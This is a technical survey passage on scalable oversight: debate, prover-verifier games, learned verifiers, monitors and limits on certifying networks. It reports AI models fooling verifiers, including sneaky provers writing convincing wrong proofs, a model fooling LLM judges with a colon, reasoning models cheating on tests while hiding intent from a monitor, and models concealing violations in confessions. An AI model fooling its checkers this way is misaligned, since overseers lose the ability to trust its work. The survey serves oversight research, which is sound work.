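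They also describe a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can do this for all computations. In the contract example, if the lawyer would reject exactly one of the 1,000 clauses, a dishonest model can report that the lawyer would approve them all. A verifier that checks 100 clauses with the lawyer has a 10% chance of finding the bad one, and it must check 990 to reach 99%. The model cannot help the verifier do better, because no evidence about a clause can replace the lawyer's answer.

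Chen and colleagues found two ways round this result. One restricts the computation and the other restricts the oracle.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a company claims that human raters would prefer its new chatbot to the old one in most of 10,000 conversations. If the true share is always above 60% or below 40%, flipping 10% of the ratings cannot change which chatbot wins, so the computation is 0.1-robust.

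The company's model must now falsify more than 1,000 ratings to get a false claim accepted. If the verifier checks 20 ratings at random, it has at most a 0.9^20 chance, about 12%, of missing all the false ones. With 66 checks, the chance falls below 0.1%.

The model must not be able to choose its lies after it sees which ratings the verifier will check. In Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol for questions that may depend on earlier answers, the prover has to commit itself first:

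1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It cannot change the list later without breaking the cryptography.
3. It proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation accepts if it receives the answers on the list. This uses an existing method by Kilian whose messages are much shorter than the list.
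4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
5. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions, and accepts only if every answer agrees.

This protocol is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. Two others also withstand a prover with unlimited computing power, but they require more work from the verifier. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions to the oracle and D is the length of the longest chain of steps. Questions may depend on earlier answers, and d is the number of levels of such dependence. The figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and security parameters.

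| Setting | Dishonest prover | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust, questions independent of earlier answers | unlimited | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | unlimited | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| oracle is a low-degree polynomial | polynomial time | 1 | n | log n |

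With a million independent questions, D = 100 and ε = 0.01, a verifier facing an unlimited prover asks the oracle only about 100 questions, but the term εℓD adds about a million steps to the verifier's work. If the verifier relies on less of the robustness, with ε = 0.0001, it asks about 10,000 questions and needs about 20,000 steps, apart from reading the input. If the oracle is a person, ε = 0.01 is probably better, since computing time is much cheaper than a person's time.

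Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that one mistake could overturn is not very reliable. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For example, several people could answer each question, with the majority answer taken as the result.

That helps less with the contract. If five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, a dishonest model can hide a bad clause by falsifying only three of the 5,000 opinions. With more lawyers per clause, it still has to falsify only about one opinion in 2,000, so the verifier needs at least about 2,000 checks, which is more than one for each clause. Robustness suits claims about what is mostly true, but a single exception would make false both the claim about the contract and the claim that an AI model never behaves catastrophically.

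The honest prover also needs the oracle's answers, which a model will usually have to get by predicting what people would say. If its predictions are wrong 1% of the time, it passes 66 checks only about half the time, even when its overall claim is true. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to catch a dishonest prover.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

The other way around the problem is to require the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, with no condition on the computation. Two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k points, so in a large enough number system they differ almost everywhere. One random check will almost certainly reveal the difference.

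The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. If the prover is honest, F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u, including points that correspond to no real question. The verifier picks u at random, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), queries the oracle on G(u), and checks that the answer equals F(u). With a million steps, an oracle of degree 100 and a number system of size 2^128, a false F passes this check with probability below 10^−30, unless the prover breaks the cryptography.

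The verifier needs to ask only one question, but it is about a random point on a polynomial that extends the database beyond its actual entries. For example, if a database has 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, the straight line through them is 3 + 2u, so the "entry" at position 10 is 23. Any database can be extended with a polynomial, but the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to do a computation over the whole database. A lawyer could not answer such a question, because it would not correspond to any clause. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

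### Adding a second prover

An opposing model could help check the contract by looking for a clause that the lawyer would reject. If it finds clause 612, the verifier asks the lawyer about that clause alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this arrangement, called debate, in 2018. They proved that a judge can use it to check every claim in PSPACE, and the result holds with any oracle. But their debaters may need unlimited computing power.

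*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adapts debate to provers that run in polynomial time. In the simplest case, the first prover writes out the computation, including every answer from the oracle. The second prover repeats the computation and marks a step as wrong, and the verifier checks that step. The second prover therefore searches for the error, which the verifier would have to do itself if there were only one prover.

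Proving an answer becomes harder if the oracle's answers vary, as people's opinions do. The first prover then has to state how likely each answer is, and the second has to estimate the same probability from samples. In the protocol's proof, the second prover draws 192d² log(100T) samples in each of T rounds, where d increases with the precision required. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, that is about 220,000 samples per round. A model could draw that many only by simulating people's answers.

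Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, proper incentives to compete, and at least one model that tells the truth. Doubly-efficient debate relaxes the first requirement, because an honest prover can win with polynomial computing power even if its opponent has far more. It still needs the other two. If both models hide the bad clause, the verifier will not detect it, whereas a sound proof with one prover does not depend on anyone's honesty.

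Debate can also fail when one side is honest. A dishonest model may produce a long argument with a flaw that its opponent cannot find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it, but only for a limited class of tasks, in which the honest prover can carry out the computation itself.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol for a broader class. The first debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims. The second, Bob, either picks one to examine further or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the sub-claim that remains.

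For example, Alice argues that most of the published papers on a question support her claim, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If at most half actually do, she has lied about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob checks a random paper from her list and finds a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she had listed 50 out of 99 papers, a single lie could change whether a majority support the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object to such a fragile argument, and Alice then loses.

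Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice lists two thirds of the papers. Over three levels, Bob then catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, a full search over the same three levels would cover almost a million. On each question, an honest debater with a true case wins whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same class, guaranteed honesty only on average over questions.

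They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least about ρ^d queries to find a flaw in an argument with d levels. A contract with 1,000 clauses that must all be acceptable has ρ = 1,000. A second model could manage the 1,000 queries for one level, but three levels would take about a billion. Debate with computationally limited models therefore also struggles when the argument has several levels and a single error can overturn the claim.

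| Approach | Assumption about the task | Assumption about the provers |
|---|---|---|
| one prover, robust computation | a small share of wrong answers never changes the result | limited computing power in the cryptographic version, otherwise none |
| one prover, low-degree oracle | the oracle follows a polynomial and can answer artificial questions | limited computing power |
| doubly-efficient debate | an honest prover can carry out the whole computation | at least one is honest |
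| Li and colleagues' debate | the claim splits into sub-claims without becoming too fragile | at least one is honest |

Nobody has yet established which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for Chen and colleagues' protocols, or whether those protocols would be efficient in practice. The protocols also require a complete description of the computation at the start. A verifier can describe a procedure such as asking the lawyer about each clause, but may have no such procedure for judging whether a new research plan is good. Li and colleagues' debaters can break a claim down as they go, although the two sides and the judge must still agree on how the sub-claims support the claim. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier that has no description of the task.

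## Training a prover and a verifier against each other

For most tasks that people give to language models, nobody can write a checker by hand. A program can test the coefficients for a greatest common divisor, but nobody knows how to write one that decides whether a legal argument is sound. Developers can instead train a second model, the verifier, on examples to tell good answers from bad ones. A learned verifier will make mistakes, and a capable prover may find them. A prover-verifier game trains the prover to convince the verifier, and uses the prover's successes to train the verifier not to be fooled.

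### Who moves first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, defined the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends one message. The verifier sees the question and the message, and gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The prover argues for yes whether or not that is true. Each player tries to minimise a loss:

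- the verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer
- the prover's loss is −log p.

If the answer is yes, a good proof helps both players. If it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier.

In this game, a player moves by choosing its strategy, which for a neural network is its weights. The outcome is an equilibrium if no player has a reason to change. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will then choose its best response. The question can appear before, between or after the moves, so there are eight possible orders.

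| Order | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifier, then prover and question in either order (2 orders) | yes | yes | nothing |
| both players at once, then question | yes | no | the players fail to coordinate |
| prover, verifier, question | no | no | the prover sends nothing useful |
| question before the verifier moves (4 orders) | no | no | the verifier ignores the prover |

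If the verifier receives the question before it chooses its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" when the answer is yes, without learning anything about checking proofs.

If the prover moves first, it has the lowest loss when it gives the verifier no information. Suppose the answer to half of the questions is yes. If the prover sends valid proofs whenever they exist, the verifier can learn to assign a probability of 99% to true claims and 1% to false ones. The prover's average loss is then ½(−ln 0.99) + ½(−ln 0.01), or about 2.3. If the prover sends the same empty message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% to every claim, and the prover's loss is only ln 2, or about 0.7.

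This temptation disappears once the verifier commits to a sound check. The prover then cannot win on false claims whatever it sends, so it does best by sending valid proofs of the true ones. Because the prover will respond this way, the verifier does best by choosing a check that is both sound and complete. If the players move at the same time, they may reach the same result, but they can also get stuck with the prover sending noise and the verifier ignoring it, since neither gains by changing alone.

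The theorem assumes that the verifier can perform some sound and complete check. It describes the equilibria but does not show that training will reach one. Anil and colleagues proved convergence only for a toy problem, in which some messages are impossible to send when the claim is false.

They also tested the game on pictures, each a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign. The verifier had to decide the plus sign's colour while looking at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the plus sign's position. If the picture had no plus sign of the right colour, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like one.

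High accuracy during this training would not have shown that the verifier was checking proofs. The prover might have had a "tell", some irrelevant feature of its messages that differed between true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim and had a precision of at least 0.99. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables give this verifier a precision of 0, which is impossible for one that accepts every true claim. The figure must be its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects, as the captions suggest.)

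### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their provers and verifiers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. The task was grade-school mathematics, where a program could check each final answer against the known one. The verifier judged whole written solutions, and in the main runs it had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

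They trained the two models in rounds:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
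3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones that worked, join the verifier's examples for the next round.

To compute the reward, the trainers subtract the average verifier score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role. For the others, the reward depends on the role:

| Score relative to average | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
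|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | wrong | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| +0.5 | right | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | right | −1 | −1 |
| −1.5 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts being convincing first. An alternative that put the role first worked less well, apparently because the two roles developed different writing styles. A tiny classifier could tell the styles apart throughout training, so the verifier could have learned to recognise the sneaky style without checking any mathematics. With the reward in the table, the styles also differed in the first round, but by the last round the classifier could distinguish them little better than chance.

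OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes two solutions to the same problem that show how the sneaky prover changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna is 9 and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Every multiplication in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to return to the question to find the mistake.

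### How robust the verifiers became

Kirchner and colleagues then trained new provers solely to fool a finished verifier. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, the attacks succeeded against the version from the first round, but none succeeded against later versions within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

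Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the prover filled its solutions with meaningless phrases. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

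These results are weaker than soundness against every prover. The definition here covers only provers from the same model family, and the experiments covered only a few attacks with limited training. Kirchner and colleagues have a theorem that links equilibrium to soundness and completeness, but it assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They acknowledge that their language models do not satisfy this assumption.

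The method also needs an answer key for training, because both the verifier's examples and the prover's rewards depend on knowing which final answers are right. Learning a verifier only removes the need for somebody to write down what a good solution looks like. For work without an answer key, such as legal arguments or research plans, developers would have to hope that checking skills learned on mathematics carry over, which the experiment did not test.

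### Tests on people in a hurry

The small verifier stood in for a human less capable than the model. To see whether the substitution worked, Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, leaving out four who did no better than guessing. The test used only problems for which a prover had produced both correct and incorrect solutions, so it excluded the easiest and hardest problems.

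For comparison, they trained a prover only to give correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

The helpful prover from the game did better on this measure. People judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's, even though the prover now solved many more problems. This is good evidence that writing for a small model can also help a human reader, at least for short arithmetic problems under severe time pressure.

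The evidence that the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 people who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone. The difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give answers that are easy to check. OpenAI reports that the game raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two final accuracies as about 60% and 80%.

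A tax of this size would discourage developers from using the method. It may arise because the model has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. A model solves a hard problem more easily if it can try several approaches, repeat itself and use its own shorthand, but a reader wants one clear argument. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model find the answer and another turn that work into a proof.

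Kim and Lee built such a system. First they trained a solver for correctness and fixed its weights. Then they trained a translator, which receives the solver's solution and rewrites it for the verifier. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it must argue for a wrong one. In the sneaky role it also receives the correct answer, so it can tell which answer to avoid without solving the problem.

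This changes the requirement for an honest prover. Kirchner and colleagues require it to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that its proof is accepted when its answer is right. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present the wrong answer, and a sound verifier should reject it. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier moves first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is sound and complete.

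They used small open models, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier, and tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| base model | 9.6% |
| trained solver | 57.0% |
| solver with translator | 56.9% |
| ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it can't have lost much accuracy. There is only weak evidence that its proofs are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's proofs looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test the proofs on people.

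The comparison with the ordinary game may also overstate the tax. The prover in that game had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

A translated proof also does not reveal how the solver reached its answer. A valid proof is enough for checking the answer, but not for an overseer who wants to know whether the solver has a hidden aim. The translator could write a flawless proof even if the solver reached the right answer for worrying reasons.

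### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the verifier reads a single message from the prover and cannot ask the random questions that make interactive proofs powerful. Such a message can prove only claims that have short certificates. Hammond and Adam-Day's neural interactive proofs let the verifier ask questions. With enough rounds, one prover can in principle prove any claim in PSPACE, the class that ordinary interactive proofs cover. Two provers that cannot communicate during the questioning can prove still more, because the verifier can check their answers against each other.

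They also found that the original theorem's link between equilibria and valid proofs can fail without restrictions like the theorem's limit of one fixed message from the prover for each input. Their game replaces each player's average loss, which can hide rare failures, with its loss on the worst input. In this game, a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first.

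However, nobody can measure the loss on every possible input. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest training a third player to search for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, but this brings back the problem that a search may miss some of them. They did not use this method in their experiments.

In the first experiment, the task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were isomorphic. The verifier was a network too limited to solve every case alone, but after training in which it could query the prover, it classified valid cases almost perfectly. It could pick a random point in one graph and query the prover for the matching point in the other, which a prover can supply reliably only if a match exists. Protocols in which the verifier could not send queries, or interacted with two provers, brought no improvement. The benefit was largest for verifiers that could not do the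 task alone but were just capable enough to use the answers.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o tried to persuade the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met their written descriptions. GPT-4o-mini had also inserted a bug into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

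Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. The solitary verifier had come to reject most programs because training reused only the cases it had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day mixed in correct verdicts to prevent this, the solitary verifier became much more accurate too. The change also reduced the share of programs that each kind of verifier got wrong on all ten attempts, their measure of worst-case performance. That measure covers a fixed test set and does not bound the error on other programs. They warn against taking the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and warn that it trains a powerful model partly to mislead.

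### Verifiers without special training

Current models can play both roles without any training for the game. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model then accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim, and the exchange could last up to 12 turns. They counted an answer as reliable if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it.

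They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Share judged reliable | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
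| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the answers that the verifier accepted were less accurate than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. A user who saw only the verdicts would not know that they had become misleading, because noticing this requires the correct answers.

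Asking Sonnet the same question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers selected more accurate answers than questioning by Haiku, but took eight model calls instead of about three. Sonnet's answers were unanimous on 72% of the GPQA questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The two methods made different mistakes, and answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested a dishonest prover. They told Sonnet, the prover, the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

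Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate deception. In a separate set of runs, it accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (15%) without a change. This is probably because questions that a strong model sincerely gets wrong are also hard for the verifier, whereas the dishonest prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too. The low figures for deliberate deception are therefore little evidence of how Haiku would do on hard questions, and no evidence of how it would do against a prover that has had thousands of attempts to learn what it accepts.

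### People as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what would have to be true for a person to serve as the verifier. Their scheme needs two numbers for each check. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the person does so. In the worst case every botched check lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most

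1 − c(1 − q).

The person accepts once the claim has passed enough checks to bring the product of these probabilities below a chosen error level. This bound holds however the model adapts its answers, but a true claim now also has to pass every check.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule satisfies all 100 requirements, and the organiser checks random ones. If a single requirement fails, each check picks it with probability 1/100. If the organiser also slips on one check in ten (c = 0.9), a false claim can pass a check with probability up to 0.991. Reducing the error to 5% then takes more than 300 checks, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once. If each slip caused a rejection, the organiser would almost certainly reject a good schedule over that many checks.

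Other tasks suit a human verifier better. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, the verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a false product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a verifier who runs five of these checks accepts a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. A verifier who spends the same total effort on one direct multiplication accepts a false product up to 6.2% of the time, because a tired person makes mistakes in a long calculation.

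The human reliability figures in both examples are assumptions, and no people took part. The scheme also requires c to hold against a model that deliberately presents true information in a confusing way. An average from a study with cooperative models would not show that it does.

### What optimisation does to an imperfect verifier

Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 fools a learned verifier. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A training run makes far more attempts than that, and it rewards the ones that succeed.

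On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, the trick that fools the verifier may be the only thing that earns a reward. If each update raises the odds of the trick by 10%, they go from 1 in 1,000 to even in 73 updates. After another 73, the model uses the trick 999 times in 1,000. The verifier is no worse than before, but its error rate was measured on attempts unlike the ones it now sees.

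An interactive proof with a soundness error of one in 1,000 does not deteriorate in this way. Guessing the verifier's coin flips correctly once does not help the prover guess the next set, so its chance of success stays at one in 1,000 however long it trains. A learned verifier normally has no such coin flips. Its mistakes are built into its weights, so an argument that fools it once will usually fool it again.

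Kirchner and colleagues observed the effect directly in one series of runs, in which they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then added the prover's solutions to the verifier's examples and repeated the process. In most cases the verifier withstood more training steps each time, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000. This shows that retraining helps, but not that a verifier would withstand more than 8,000 steps, so a developer who trains for longer needs new evidence. In the flawed pilot, people found the resulting solutions no easier to judge from one round to the next.

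Models also exploit judges without being asked to. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged answers by comparing them with a reference solution. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and produced only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. Even a single colon could fool several widely used judges. In Kim and Lee's 2026 experiment, the sneaky translator again found convincing false proofs in the second round, after the verifier had trained on those from the first.

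Once someone has seen such flaws, a developer can easily repair them by adding the meaningless answers to the judge's training examples. Exploits that also look right to the developer are more worrying. Hubinger's condition that training should move a model away from the catastrophic region fails in that case, because training rewards the model for whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Validating with a detector and training against it

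A developer can use the same imperfect detector in two ways, with very different effects. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and the detector misses 5% of deceptive models and passes every honest one.

A developer who only validates does not use the detector in training and discards any model that fails. Out of 1,000 runs, 800 honest models and 10 deceptive ones pass, so about 1.2% of the accepted models are deceptive.

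If the developer trains against the detector, a deceptive model can raise its reward by becoming honest or by becoming harder to detect. Suppose half of the 200 deceptive models become honest and the other half become undetectable. All 1,000 models now pass, and 100 of them, or 10%, are deceptive. Training has halved the number of deceptive models, but far more of them are accepted than with validation.

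Validation also loses its value if the developer repeats it often enough. If every run produced a deceptive model, one in twenty would still pass, and the developer would have a 64% chance of getting at least one pass within 20 runs. A failed validation is therefore a reason to look for the cause, and the number of attempts should count in judging the final pass. But 20 attempts select for models that fool the detector far less strongly than thousands of training updates that each follow the detector's score.

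Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried both uses in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model being trained on programming tasks sometimes cheated, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and often said so in its written reasoning. A weaker model that monitored this reasoning was good at catching the cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the model still cheated at a significant rate after heavy optimisation but no longer revealed its intention in the reasoning, which made the monitor less useful.

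Prover-verifier games train the prover against the verifier, so the verifier's approval is weak evidence about the final prover. A test that was not used in training, such as evaluation by human judges or a second verifier, gives better evidence.

### Confessions

OpenAI has also trained a model to report its own violations. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 Thinking write a confession after its answer, saying whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated could therefore admit it without losing the reward for its answer.

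The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is plausible for blatant violations, since describing what happened takes less effort than inventing a consistent cover story. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or overlooked more than a fifth of its violations. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

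The judge can check only part of a confession. If the model admits to deleting a test, the judge can confirm this from a record of the model's actions. But to confirm a report that the model did nothing wrong, the judge would have to rule out every violation, including those that left no trace and those that exist only in the model's intentions. The model may also have made a mistake without knowing it. And because the judge is itself a learned verifier, a model could learn to write confessions that only look candid.

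An admission is still useful to an overseer, because a model gains little by inventing violations, and the overseer can then reject the answer or investigate. A confession that reports no violations is much weaker evidence, because a model hiding a violation can write the same few words as a model that committed none, and there is no bound on how often the judge will believe the false report.

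## Certifying a network's behaviour on every input

A proof about the network itself, unlike a confession, could cover every input in some set, including inputs nobody thought to test. Several theorems limit what such proofs can achieve, and some researchers conclude that nobody can ever certify an AI system as safe.

### What no verifier can decide

The most general limit is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, and it states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

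Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given AI model is acceptable. For any ordinary program P, we could build a model that responds to every prompt by running P and then, if P finishes, doing something catastrophic. If P runs forever, the model never does anything, which is acceptable. We could therefore use the algorithm to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also describes a model that contains a copy of such an algorithm, runs it on the model's own code, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

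These arguments apply only to programs that may run forever. A network with a fixed input size always finishes, so a verifier could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many, since a prompt of just 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible forms. An agent that calls a network in a loop might never stop, so Melo and colleagues recommend building in a limit on the number of steps.

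The obstacle to certifying a finite network is computing time. Many networks are built from neurons that apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input breaks a given specification is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve any NP-complete problem in general.

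One such puzzle asks whether variables can take the values 1 (true) and 0 (false) so that every clause in a list holds. A network can encode it:

1. For the clause "x or y or not z", compute 1 − ReLU(z − x − y). This is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not.
2. Add up these values for all m clauses.
3. For each variable x, subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so fractional values are no help.

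The output reaches m only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine whether the output stays below m could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

A prover does not remove the difficulty. If every safe network had a short certificate of its safety, every puzzle without a solution would have a short certificate that it has none, and most computer scientists believe this is impossible too. Interactive proofs cover such claims, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

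### Two impossibility theorems about alignment

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can simultaneously be sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (certify every aligned one) and fast (run in polynomial time).

Agarwal's first theorem states that no sound and complete verifier for all ReLU networks can be fast, assuming the puzzles above have no fast solution. For architectures that can run any program, Rice's theorem shows that no such verifier exists at all. Agarwal notes that the ReLU result is the one that applies to deployed language models, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

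The second theorem states that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete. It assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on that set, only one of which is aligned. Agarwal's example is a family of classifiers that output 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there cannot distinguish the aligned classifier from the misaligned one. After n queries, some untested interval at least 1/(n + 1) wide remains. If the limit for alignment lies in the middle of that interval, a sound verifier must reject the aligned classifiers whose thresholds fall in the interval.

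This proof works only if the verifier learns about a system by trying inputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read the threshold only needs to compare it with 0.05. The second theorem therefore applies to testing but not to proofs that use a network's weights. Agarwal's main conclusion still holds because it follows from the first theorem.

The paper's experiment illustrates the difference. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then checked it with a method that analyses its weights. The method certified a region covering 49% of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, but failed on a region covering 64%. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false on the full square, in which case certifying it would have been an error. Agarwal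 nevertheless treats the failure as confirmation of the theorems.

### Demanding a model that is easy to check

The theorems concern verifiers that must reach the right verdict on every model. An overseer that rejects by default has an easier job, because it can reject acceptable models that lack a proof. Proof-carrying code works despite Rice's theorem for the same reason.

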